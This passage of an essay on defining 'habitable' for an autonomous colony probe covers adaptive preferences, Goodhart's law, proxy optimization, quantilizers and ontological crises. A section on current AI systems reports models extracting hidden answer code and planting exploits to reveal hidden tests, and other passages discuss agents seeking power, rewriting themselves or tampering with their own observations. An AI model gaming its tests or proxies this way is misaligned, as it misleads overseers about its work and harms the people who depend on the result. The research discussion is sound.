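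Under the human-referring order, success depends almost entirely on whether digital persons are people, and philosophers have no agreed test for that. If they are, the probe could carry the whole population in its memory and meet much of the order as soon as it landed. It might also count itself as the first resident. "Raise children" is harder to apply to digital persons because copying an adult mind produces another adult, though digital parents could perhaps start a new mind from scratch and teach it.

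### People who approve of their conditions

In the last of the six cases, the air is good but the residents have bad lives. They might work sixteen hours a day, have no say in how the colony runs, and have learned since infancy to want nothing else. Even so, they live there, raise children and would choose to stay.

In *Sour Grapes*, Elster calls wants that adjust to what is available "adaptive preferences". His example is the fox in the fable, who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he thought he couldn't have them. Yet if satisfying wants is all that matters, Elster observes, keeping the grapes from him does no harm. If preferences adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy them, so satisfaction could not help anyone choose between policies.

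Residents' approval of a probe's colony can therefore lose its value as evidence. Suppose people with an ordinary upbringing approve of a good colony 90% of the time and of a bad one 20% of the time. One resident's approval then multiplies the odds that the colony is good by 4.5. If residents whose upbringing shaped their views approve of either colony 95% of the time, their approval does not change the odds.

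People's judgments of their conditions can be shaped without anyone intending it. Nussbaum, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, describes women she met in Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government education programme reached their village, they did not think of themselves as malnourished or of their conditions as unhealthy. Afterwards they protested to the local government and asked for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. A colony exposed to a slow toxin could be like that village before the programme. If everybody had felt tired since childhood, nobody would have a reason to call it an illness. Testing the water or people's blood would be more reliable than asking their opinion, provided the probe tested for the right substance.

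Nussbaum places her own view between two extremes. Under "subjective welfarism", all existing preferences are equally good guides to policy, which would have meant leaving the village as it was. Under "Platonism", policy ignores preferences altogether and rests on an independent argument about what is good. She objects that this shows too little respect for people's experience, such as that of these women, who were happy with the changes and would not have gone back. She proposes a list of central capabilities, things that people should be able to do or be, whether or not they choose to use them. She defends the list by independent argument and partly by its agreement with what informed people want. Designers could replace "would choose to stay" in the order with such a list. The sixteen-hour days would fail by that standard, but like the list of ranges, it could leave something out.

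Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, proposes distinguishing harmful from harmless adaptation by whether the influence is covert, meaning that the person necessarily doesn't know what explains the preference. The fox could hardly go on believing that the grapes were sour if he saw why he believed it. Someone who deliberately learns to enjoy what is available already knows why they enjoy it.

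This suggests testing a colony by telling the residents how their upbringing formed their wishes and seeing whether they still have those wishes. The test would expose a colony that relied on secrecy, but a thorough upbringing could teach children to approve of having been shaped. Colburn discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she disapproves of herself for not wanting to. Her considered opinion comes from that upbringing, so her reluctance may be the better guide to what she wants.

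Philosophers disagree about how much an adaptive preference should count. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, autonomy depends only on how people reflect on their preferences in procedural theories, while strong substantive theories rule out some preferences, such as a wish to be a slave, however carefully the person has reflected. The shaped colony might pass on a procedural theory if its residents can reflect critically. Some theories also require a wide enough range of significant options, and a colony with no ship might fail that requirement even if life there was excellent.

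The designers can't simply discard every adapted preference, because anyone who grows up in a colony adapts to it. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many such preferences are rational, and that the person's own appraisal separates the good ones from the bad. A colonist who has grown fond of the cold has probably not been wronged. The designers also can't ask for a population that nobody has shaped. Hein and Baxter note that a seedship could imprint children with religious or libertarian values, and that parents and teachers in every society pass on values too. If the machines tried not to instill values, accidents of the founding might have more influence. In James Hogan's novel *Voyage from Yesteryear*, robots supply the first children with everything they need, and generations later nobody has ever thought of restricting the supply of goods.

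### Ranges as a screen, people as the goal

Designers could combine the two definitions. The probe would use the ranges of physical conditions to screen sites, but its goal would be a place where people who understood the conditions and were able to leave would choose to live and raise children. Finding a site within the ranges would only be evidence that the probe had met that goal.

| | Ranges | People | Hybrid |
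|---|---|---|---|
| Can the probe run the test before thawing embryos? | Yes | No | It can run the screen, but can only predict the choice |
| Omitted variables | Never count | Count once they affect people | Count in the goal, but the prediction may miss them |
| Manipulating the residents | Doesn't change the result | Can produce a pass | Depends on whose choice the goal refers to |
| What counts as human | Matters only when designers pick the ranges | Can decide the verdict | Matters for the ranges and the goal |

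The hybrid gives the probe a reason to keep looking for the toxin. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a planet within the ranges has a hazard missing from the list, and that raising animals there for thirty years would reveal 80% of such hazards, with no false alarms. If the animals stay healthy, the chance of a hazard falls from 10% to $0.02/0.92$, or about 2%. A probe with only the list gains nothing from this trial, because the planet is already within the ranges.

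A screen can also discard good sites. The lava tube fails on gravity, so the probe would reject it without predicting whether people would stay. Designers could widen the range, or use the ranges only to decide which sites the probe inspects first. But with a weaker screen, the probe would rely more on its prediction, which is much less certain than a pressure reading.

The hybrid suits "habitable" better than "settlement". People might well choose to live in an empty habitat, so the counterfactual can be true before anyone has moved in. To define a settlement, the designers would have to add that people actually live there, which the probe could not confirm until after it had committed itself.

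The designers also have to specify who is choosing. If the choosers are the colonists, with the wishes their upbringing gave them, the shaped colony passes. If they are people from the designers' own society, the shaped colony probably fails, but so does a healthy colony of altered people, because an unmodified person couldn't breathe there. The choosers might instead be people with the colonists' bodies and an upbringing free of manipulation. Since every upbringing shapes people, the designers would then have to say which influences count as manipulation.

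The probe has to predict the choice from a model of people, because no instrument can measure a counterfactual, however well specified. That model can itself omit variables, including social ones. If an omitted variable had the same value for everyone in the data, the model can't predict what happens when it changes, just as trials on Earth could not show what carbon dioxide does to people in weightlessness.

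For a seedship, one such variable is growing up among human adults. Nearly everyone whose choices could go into the model grew up this way, but the first colonists will not. Hein and Baxter found little on the subject, and what they found is mixed. In the 1970s a group of deaf children in Nicaragua developed their own sign language, which suggests that children can create part of a culture without inheriting it. But those children had adults to look after them. One writer, Kemp, speculated that infants without adults might invent simple tools, develop religious impulses and perhaps go to war. The palaeoanthropologist Ian Tattersall predicted that they would develop pathologically and die out.

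Neither prediction covers children with android parents. The probe could test its model by raising a small first group and seeing what they chose, but if the model were wrong, those children would already be living with the consequences.

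## What happens when a proxy for habitability is optimized

A probe can't directly measure whether a place is good for people, so it has to use proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what the designers want. The ranges in the hybrid definition are one proxy, and the probe's prediction of whether people would stay is another. A proxy can describe places well and still be a bad target. Calculating a planet's Earth Similarity Index doesn't change the planet, but a probe that searches thousands of sites for the highest score, or rebuilds a site to raise its score, can make the score a poor guide to what the designers wanted.

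Goodhart's law comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four versions: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In the paper's model, $G$ is the true goal and $M$ is the proxy. The decision-maker can't observe $G$, so they accept only the states of the world where $M$ is above some threshold.

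### Picking the best of a thousand sites

Ordinary measurement error is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. If $M$ equals $G$ plus random noise, a site with a very high score is probably good, but the noise has probably also raised its score.

Suppose a probe surveys 1,000 sites whose true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Its measurement errors are independent of quality and also have mean 0 and variance 1. The scores then have variance 2, or a standard deviation of about 1.41. The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning site scores about $3.24\times1.41\approx4.6$. Half the variance in the scores comes from error, so the site's expected true quality is half its score:

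$$E[G\mid M]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}\,M=\frac{1}{1+1}\times4.6=2.3$$

The highest-scoring site is still the best choice, because no other site has a higher expected quality. But a Founder probe also has to decide whether that site is good enough. If children need a true quality of at least 3 and the site scores 4.6, the chance that its true quality reaches 3 is only about 16%.

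Smith and Winkler (2006) studied this kind of disappointment in *The optimizer's curse* and proposed adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods. The adjustment can change the ranking if the probe has measured some sites more precisely than others. A site scoring 4 with an error variance of 1 has an expected quality of 2, while one scoring 3 with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected quality of 2.4. The disappointment also grows with the number of options. If all the options are equally good, it averages about 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates with three options and about 2 with thirty, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

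*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. The objection is fair because the relationship between $M$ and $G$ hasn't collapsed, and a probe can correct for its errors if their size is known.

However, the correction is only as accurate as the probe's estimate of its errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors produce only a weak Goodhart effect. If the errors instead follow a power law, which makes very large errors fairly common, and their tail is thicker than the goal's, $M$ and $G$ are negatively correlated among the highest-scoring states.

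A cruder example shows how a few large errors can make a longer search worse. Suppose 1% of sites have a mineral in the soil that makes the instruments read 10 whatever the true quality. Among 1,000 sites, about ten will have the mineral, and they will rank highest. The winner's expected quality is then 0, the same as that of a site picked at random. A probe that looked at only ten sites would have a 90% chance of finding none with the mineral, and the expected quality of the site it chose would be about 1.

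### Leaving familiar conditions or changing them

Extremal Goodhart occurs when the search reaches conditions where the old relationship between the proxy and habitability no longer holds. Suppose the designers studied towns from high mountains down to sea level, where the partial pressure of oxygen runs from about 95 to 160 mmHg. People do better with more oxygen over this range, and a straight line might fit the data well. A probe that follows the line upward could fill its domes with oxygen at 600 mmHg, which would damage the residents' lungs within days and make fires much harder to control.

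In that example the designers' model was too simple. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe regime changes, where the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes beyond some point. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds faster than it was built to measure. A probe looking for wind power might pick the windiest site where the readings are within what its domes can withstand, but the real wind there could be strong enough to destroy them.

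*Embedded Agency* (2019) likens regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. It describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up. For example, a small trial dome that never reached 600 mmHg would not reveal a problem that begins at that pressure.

Causal Goodhart arises when the probe changes a site instead of choosing one. Suppose that, among the planets within reach, oxygen-rich air usually comes from plants, which also provide food and soil. A probe that selects planets for their oxygen will mostly find planets with plants, but one that makes oxygen by splitting water will get the same reading without the food or soil. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation, and compare it to a teacher changing pupils' marks.

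The probe can cause the same kind of trouble even when its data is correct. In another of their examples, somebody uses an accurate model of wind speed to decide where to put windmills, then builds so many that they slow the wind. A Founder probe could likewise start with a correct map of the wind and make it inaccurate by building.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with a different goal. An empty planet has no inhabitants to game the proxy, but a Founder probe might bring many machines that pursue separate goals. Suppose its mining robots draw up a shortlist of sites and the probe picks the one with the highest habitability score, which is the site's true quality plus an error $X$. If the robots know how the probe's instruments err, they can choose sites where $X$ multiplied by the difference between the site's ore richness and the average is large. Their shortlist will contain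 ore-rich sites with errors that raise their scores and ore-poor sites with errors that lower them. Picking the highest score favours the first group, so the probe tends to settle where ore is rich, even though it never considered ore.

If designers reward a probe for each hazard it removes from a site, it can earn more by creating hazards first. Manheim and Garrabrant recount a similar story, possibly untrue, in which British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

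### Proxies that leave something out

Because the list of ranges omitted a toxin, the probe failed to notice that the planet was already poisonous. An optimizer can also make an omitted condition worse. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that this must happen under certain conditions.

In the model, a state of the world has $L$ attributes that people care about, such as warmth or shielding from radiation. People's utility $U$ increases with each attribute. Resources are limited, so a state $s$ is possible only if $C(s)\leq 0$, where the constraint function $C$ also increases with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The designers give the machine a proxy that depends on only $J$ of the attributes, with $J<L$, and increases with each of those. The machine then keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

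Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. The proof is short. If some omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

Suppose a probe has 12 units of resources to divide among pressure $p$, warmth $w$ and shielding $s$. People need all three, so the true value of the habitat is $p\times w\times s$, but the designers left out shielding and used $p\times w$ as the proxy. An equal split gives each attribute 4 units, for a true value of 64 and a proxy of 16. The proxy reaches its maximum of 36 when pressure and warmth get 6 units each, which leaves none for shielding and makes the true value 0. The table shows a probe that starts with plenty of shielding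 and gradually moves resources into the two attributes it measures.

| Shielding | Pressure and warmth, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| 6 | 3 | 9 | 54 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 2 | 5 | 25 | 50 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 30.25 | 30.25 |
| 0 | 6 | 36 | 0 |

The proxy works for the first half of the journey because the habitat had more shielding than it needed. Anyone who tested the probe then would find that a higher proxy value meant a better habitat. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show the same rise and fall in a model of a website that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but the proxy includes only the first two. People gain at first, then lose as the system takes resources from the two attributes the proxy omits.

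In the 12-unit case the damage stops at zero, but the second theorem covers cases where it can go further. If at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level. This holds for every such proxy exactly when, for each level of utility, the states that are possible and at least that good form a compact set. Roughly, this means that a big enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad.

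Both theorems depend on the attributes competing for the same resources. If the probe builds in a lava tube, the rock might provide 4 units of shielding by itself. The probe can then put all 12 units into pressure and warmth, and the true value is $6\times6\times4=144$, even though the proxy still omits shielding. So an omission is much more dangerous when the omitted attribute needs resources that the probe could use for something else. This is likely to be true of many attributes in a habitat where every kilogram and kilowatt has several possible uses.

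Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to make the machine hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. This would prevent the collapse in the table, but a probe that started with 8 units of shielding would have to keep all of them, leaving the true value at 32. The remedy also requires identifying the omitted attributes, and the designers left some out because they hadn't thought of them.

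The other remedy is for people to update the proxy as conditions change, so that it always covers the attributes where extra resources would do the most good. They must react quickly compared with the machine, which people on Earth could not do for a probe around another star. The guarantee that this works also assumes that the machine doesn't waste resources. Without that assumption, the only choice that is safe in the worst case is to switch the machine off immediately.

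### Would a lower target be enough?

One response is to have the probe stop searching once it finds an option that is good enough, instead of maximizing anything. Herbert Simon called this satisficing. In *Satisficing and Maximizing*, Byron identifies an early statement of the idea in an essay where Simon argued that the classic rules of choice require calculations no human can perform.

Stopping at a target can work very well in the table's example. A probe ordered to raise the proxy to 16 and stop will end at the equal split, the best possible outcome, if it moves resources gradually. With a target of 25, it would stop at a true value of 50. But someone has to choose the target, and the designers found 16 only by using the true value. The allocation with no shielding also meets the target of 16, so a probe that jumped straight to it would have obeyed the order.

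A cap on the proxy has a further weakness when the future is uncertain. Suppose anything above 16 counts the same as 16, but leaks may lower pressure and warmth after the probe has finished. Each unit the probe moves from shielding into pressure or warmth raises the chance that the proxy stays at least 16. If the probe maximizes that chance and has no other use for its resources, it still ends with no shielding, because it has put everything into extra pressure and warmth as a safety margin.

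The blog post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* distinguishes a cap of this kind from a threshold on *expected* utility. A capped agent that has built enough paperclips might keep counting them obsessively to be more certain that it has enough. An agent with a threshold would stop once its expected utility was high enough. However, the post argues that an agent able to modify itself could easily reach the threshold by turning itself into a maximizer.

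One commenter's game show example also applies to a probe choosing a site. The probe's target is an expected site quality of 9, and it is equally likely to land in either of two regions. The first has only a site of quality 8. In the second, the probe would find a site of quality 9 and later one of quality 10. A satisficer would stop at 9, so its expected quality before landing is 8.5, below the target. A maximizer would hold out for 10, so its expected quality is 9. The satisficer can therefore meet its target only by rewriting itself before landing so that it would hold out for 10.

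Other commenters point out that a satisficer that already expects to meet its target has no need to rewrite itself. That seems right, but the target still permits it to do so, or to follow any other dangerous plan that would meet the target. The formal results in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which cover both satisficing and maximizing, give a reason to worry about which plan it would choose. They suggest that for most goals, both kinds of agent tend towards actions that keep more outcomes within reach, which often include acquiring power.

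Jessica Taylor's proposed quantilizer starts with a probability distribution over ordinary actions, such as those a human engineer might take. The machine ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that this limits the expected harm, even from harms nobody thought to mention. The expected harm is at most 10 times that of following the ordinary distribution when $q=0.1$, and at most 100 times when $q=0.01$. If human engineers would leave the shielding dangerously thin in 2% of their plans, a probe that picked from the top tenth would do so at most 20% of the time. For the top hundredth, the calculated limit is 200%, so it provides no guarantee about the shielding.

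In the 12-unit case, a quantilizer does better than a maximizer, but lowering $q$ doesn't always help. Suppose the ordinary distribution makes every division of the 12 units equally likely. A random choice from all divisions then has an average true value of about 29, compared with about 34 for a random choice from the top third by proxy and about 20 for one from the top tenth. The maximizer picks the division with the highest proxy score, which has a true value of 0.

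Taylor also found that quantilizers behave badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions often have extremely good or bad results. The proposal depends heavily on the distribution of ordinary actions. Engineers have never built a town on another planet, so the distribution of what they would ordinarily do there would have to be extrapolated from Earth.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still lists satisficers and quantilizers among possible safeguards, based on the intuition that finding an exploit takes more optimization than finding the desired behaviour. That is true of the probe that slowly drains its shielding, but not of cases where the exploit is easier than the intended solution, as it sometimes is in tests of current AI systems.

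### Exploited criteria in current AI systems

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left adversarial Goodhart out of its results because the models in its experiments weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy, but it warned that later models might be. Since then, models in several evaluations have exploited the tests meant to measure their work.

One of the clearest cases comes from METR, which evaluates what AI systems can do. It estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model can complete half the time. In June 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software (METR, 2026). METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows as cheating. In one task the model extracted hidden source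 code that described the expected answer. In others it put exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

METR's estimate of the model's ability depended on how it scored these attempts. Counting them as failures gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks had no remaining data. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust, and notes that prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this didn't change any of its conclusions.

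*BenchShield* (2026) examined 456 records of AI agents working on benchmark tasks and found exploits in 314 of them, or 69%. That figure is not an estimate of the rate for AI agents in general. The timing of the exploits is more useful to anyone designing a probe, because the agents did legitimate work first, so neither a scan of the environment at the start nor a check of the final answer would catch the exploit. A final inspection of a habitat might have the same weakness.

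More capable systems don't always exploit their criteria more. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes a 2022 finding by Pan and colleagues that more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), however, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks and never used an exploit, while GPT-4o completed 79.5% and used one in 0.9% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest rate, 13.9%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares it with its sibling DeepSeek-V3, which had a rate of 0.6%. R1-Zero had gone through additional reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn higher rewards. A comparison within one model family is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that optimizing harder for a measured reward encourages exploits.

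*EvalSafetyGap* also warns against pooling different kinds of exploit into a single rate. A model that steals hidden answers is breaking the rules of its task, while one that neglects whatever its tests don't measure may be doing what its reward encourages, like the probe with no shielding. Better test security would stop the theft, but the neglect would continue until somebody added the missing quality to the reward.

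All of these results come from software tasks and computer games, where people could check the records afterwards. Nobody has tested whether a machine building a habitat would behave the same way, and trials on Earth might not settle the question. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted exploits in 21 games and found that a model's tendency to use them in one setting didn't predict its behaviour in another. A probe that never exploited a criterion in any simulation could still do so on the planet, perhaps by warming the air around its thermometers if heating the whole dome proved too difficult.

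## Carrying a goal into a new model of the world

A probe that never exploits its criterion could still lose its goal through an ontological crisis. When it replaces the model in which its designers defined "habitable", a term from the old model may have no counterpart in the new one, or may cover two different things.

### When the old terms disappear

Peter de Blanc was the first to define the problem, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He imagines an agent that understands the world through classical physics and aims to keep some region at a set temperature. Its utility function depends on temperature, which depends on how atoms move. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer basic objects and may not appear in the model at all. The agent can predict the world better, but it can't work out how good any outcome is until its utility function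 is translated into the new model's terms.

Alignment researchers often use the example of a machine with unlimited computing power that has to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. They chose this goal because it looks easy to define: diamond is carbon in which each atom bonds to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers treat carbon atoms as basic objects, and the machine then discovers nuclear physics. Its best model now contains protons, neutrons and electrons, but nothing labelled "carbon".

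A person would decide that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons, and keep the same goal. It is hard to write a general procedure for this before anyone knows what the new model will contain. Even the six-proton answer is incomplete, because nuclear physics distinguishes ordinary carbon-12 from carbon-14, half of which decays into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. The old definition didn't mention isotopes, so it doesn't settle whether a carbon-14 diamond counts.

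In *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) argues that researchers have been treating several problems as one. Sometimes the new model describes the same things in more detail, as with the diamond. Sometimes the level of detail stays the same but the surroundings change what a concept means. A goal may also refer to something that doesn't exist, like an order to find someone's sister when that person has no sister. Each problem may need its own solution. Pärnpuu adds that these problems haven't caused much practical trouble yet because programmers can adjust a system's representation by hand. Nobody could do that for a probe around another star.

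### De Blanc's translation map

De Blanc proposed a procedure for finite-state models, which have a fixed number of hidden states. At each step the agent makes a move, and the world enters a new state with probabilities that depend on the move and the previous state. The agent then gets a sensor reading that depends probabilistically on the new state. A model consists of a matrix of transition probabilities $T^x$ for each possible move $x$, and a matrix $A$ that gives the probability of each reading in each state. The agent keeps the same moves and sensors when it changes models.

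Call the old model $O_0$ and the new one $O_1$. The agent knows what each old state is worth, so it needs a translation map $\phi$ from new states to old ones. The map is stochastic, which means that it can spread a new state over several old ones. If $\phi_{ij}$ is the probability it gives to old state $i$ when the new state is $j$, then the value of the new state is

$$U_1(j)=\sum_i \phi_{ij}\,U_0(i)$$

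If the map sends a new state with probability 0.7 to an old state worth 1, and otherwise to one worth 0, the new state is worth 0.7.

De Blanc wants the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. Two models with the same structure should match state for state, and two with nearly the same structure should nearly match. To find such a map, he adds a second one from old states to new, which he writes $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be a true inverse. Together, the maps should let each model simulate the other, which computer scientists call bisimulation. For example, the agent can predict the effect of a move in the new model by translating the current state into the old model, making the move there and translating the result back. The sensor readings should agree as well, so $A_0\phi$ should be close to $A_1$.

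He measures the remaining mismatch with Kullback-Leibler divergence. For two probability distributions $p$ and $q$, this is

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero if the distributions are identical, and becomes very large if $q$ gives almost no probability to something that $p$ makes likely. For matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns. The agent then chooses $\phi$ and $\phi^{-1}$ to minimize

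$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1})$$

The two sensor terms here follow de Blanc's verbal description. His printed formula multiplies each term by an extra map, which makes the matrix dimensions incompatible.

He tried the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four places, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc ran a hill-climbing program, which makes small improvements until none are left, from ten random starting points. It found several local optima, and the best of them gave this map:

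| Place in the new model | Place in the old model | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

The agent should therefore still go to the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc says that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting point. This is fair for the old model, where every place returns to itself at least 85% of the time, but in the new model the middle place does so only 28% of the time. Some loss is unavoidable because the translation has to fit five places into four.

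The corridor is a favourable case because the place the agent values has a unique sensor reading. If the goal had been the second place from the left, the same map would have given a value of 1 to the new second place and about 0.5 to the middle one. The agent would then treat the middle as half a success, which nobody intended.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It also doesn't cover continuous quantities or an agent that replaces its sensors. In practice, he expects programmers to specify a family of possible models and translate the utility function into all of them before switching the agent on. A Founder probe could use this approach only if its designers had included the right model of a planet they had never seen.

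### A site that turns out to be poisonous

An even smaller case than the corridor shows a more basic weakness in the method. Suppose a probe's old model has two kinds of site: "habitable" sites, which give a green sensor reading and have a value of 1, and "not habitable" sites, which give a red reading and have a value of 0. The probe then learns some toxicology, and its new model has three kinds: harmless sites that give a green reading, slowly poisonous sites that also give a green reading, and sites that give a red reading.

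In the old model each state has its own reading, so $A_0$ is the identity matrix and $A_0\phi$ is just $\phi$. The sensor readings match perfectly only if

$$\phi=A_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The columns stand for harmless green, poisonous green and red sites, and the rows for "habitable" and "not habitable". The map sends both kinds of green site to "habitable", so the poisonous site gets the same value as the harmless one, 1, and the red site gets 0.

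The transition terms don't fix the problem. If sites never change from one kind to another, this map also has the best total score. The score isn't perfect, because the old model can't distinguish the two green kinds, but moving the poisonous site towards "not habitable" makes it worse.

Suppose instead that the new model predicts some visible damage, so that each poisonous site has a 1% chance of turning red at each step. The best map then lowers a poisonous site's value, but only to about 0.996. The method compares predictions one step at a time, so a slow poison hardly changes the value.

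The probe's new model does record which sites have the poison. But the translation preserves whatever helps to predict readings and moves, and the matrices don't include the designers' reason for valuing green sites, which was that people could live there.

Adjusting the formula would not solve this. A second probe's new model might split the green sites into those with pale rock and those with dark rock, a difference that doesn't matter to anyone. Its matrices could be identical to the first probe's. De Blanc requires the map to ignore the names of the states, so both probes must get the same values. Yet the designers would want the first probe to give one of its green kinds a value of 0, and the second to give both a value of 1. No procedure that uses only the old values and the structure of the two models can produce the values the designers want in both cases.

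The designers could add more to the old model, such as residents who can be healthy or ill. A poisonous site would then behave differently from a harmless one in the old model's terms, and the map could reflect the difference. This would help with any hazard that affects something in the model, but the designers would again have to think of what to include.

### Ways to avoid the translation

An agent could avoid an ontological crisis if its goal referred only to its percepts, the raw inputs from its sensors, which stay the same however much its model changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, has this kind of goal. It tries to maximize the numbers arriving in its reward channel. De Blanc rejects the approach because designers care about the world, and any reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate.

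Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, recounts an argument by Ring and Orseau about how far this could go. They imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent replace its own observations. Let $P$ be the probability, in the agent's estimate, that such a box exists, and let $r$ be the average reward it expects without using one, on a scale where the box gives 1. Trying to use the box is worth at least $P$, and leaving it alone is worth at most $rP+(1-P)$. The box is therefore the better choice whenever

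$$P>\frac{1}{2-r}$$

If $r$ is 0.9, the agent needs to be about 91% sure that the box exists, and it can become more certain by exploring. Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs. Even without a box, the approach does not address the poisonous site, which already gives the green reading that the probe is seeking.

Hibbard's own proposal computes utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history of actions and observations, and then calculates utility from the state of that model. If $h$ is the history, $q$ is the model that best explains it, and $z$ is a possible history of the model's hidden states, then

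$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

To show why such an agent would leave the delusion box alone, Hibbard describes an environment with three on-off variables, two of which the agent can see. The agent earns utility when its action matches the third. This hidden variable copies one of the visible ones a step later, so an agent that keeps watching always knows its value. An agent that overwrites its own readings has to work out the value by counting forwards through a repeating pattern, which has a 1% chance of breaking at each step and so only a 37% chance of lasting 100 steps. The agent therefore gains more utility from accurate observations than from pleasant ones. Hibbard gives examples instead of a general proof, and notes that in a fully predictable environment the agent would have no reason to keep observing once it had learned the model.

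The designers don't know in advance what model the agent will learn, so they can't write the utility function directly in terms of that model. Hibbard has them supply specifications instead, such as a person's name, address and photographs, and the agent looks for something in its model that fits. If nothing fits, the agent fails or keeps learning to look for a match. It's also possible that several things fit equally well. Hibbard assumes that a matching algorithm exists and doesn't discuss how it would work.

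This could handle the poisonous site better than de Blanc's map, because the designers can put their reason for valuing a place into the specification. "A site with a green reading" would match both kinds of site, but "a site where people stay healthy" could match only the harmless one, provided that the probe's model covers human health. That is a human-referring definition, so the designers would still have to decide who counts as people and what counts as health, and the matching algorithm would have to carry that decision over to the new model.

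Another idea is to keep the old ontology only for evaluation. The agent could use any physics for prediction and planning, but could assign value only to descriptions in the original terms. Its designers could then read those evaluations. However, the agent would still need a map such as $\phi$ to translate its predictions into the original terms. Feeding its sensor readings straight into the old model would avoid the translation, but the agent would then be ignoring what it had learned. Either way, an old model with only "habitable" and "not habitable" cannot represent the poison.

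### The pointers problem

De Blanc's agent starts with a goal in its own terms and then adopts a new model of the world. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* argues that a machine that has to serve somebody else's goals faces much the same difficulty from the start. In his account, people's values are mostly functions of latent variables, which people infer using their models of the world but don't observe. A stranger's happiness is one example, since people want strangers to be happy and not merely to look happy.

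A latent variable belongs to a model, and the model may be wrong. Wentworth asks what a machine should do for somebody who values the happiness of ghosts. There are no ghosts to make happy, and the person doesn't just want to believe the ghosts are happy. The machine may predict the world badly if it adopts the person's model, but the variables the person cares about may not exist in its own. The pointers problem is to say which functions of which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in somebody's model, if any do, and what "correspond" means.

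Asking people directly doesn't get around this. Suppose a machine asks people to rank possible worlds based on pictures. In Wentworth's example, one world contains a genocide that few pictures show. People rank that world as highly as a peaceful one, and the machine may learn that they want to avoid only genocides that appear in the news. It could ask them to rank its plans instead, but they may not be able to predict the results, and a plan may not fit into their model of the world. Premodern people, for instance, might have had no way to think about genetic engineering.

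Even if a capable machine understood English well enough to know what people meant by "happy" or "habitable", its designers would still have to make it act on that understanding. It might instead pursue whatever its reward function scored. The concept the machine found most useful might also differ from theirs. Physicists, for example, have kept words such as "gravity" through several theories while changing what they meant by them.

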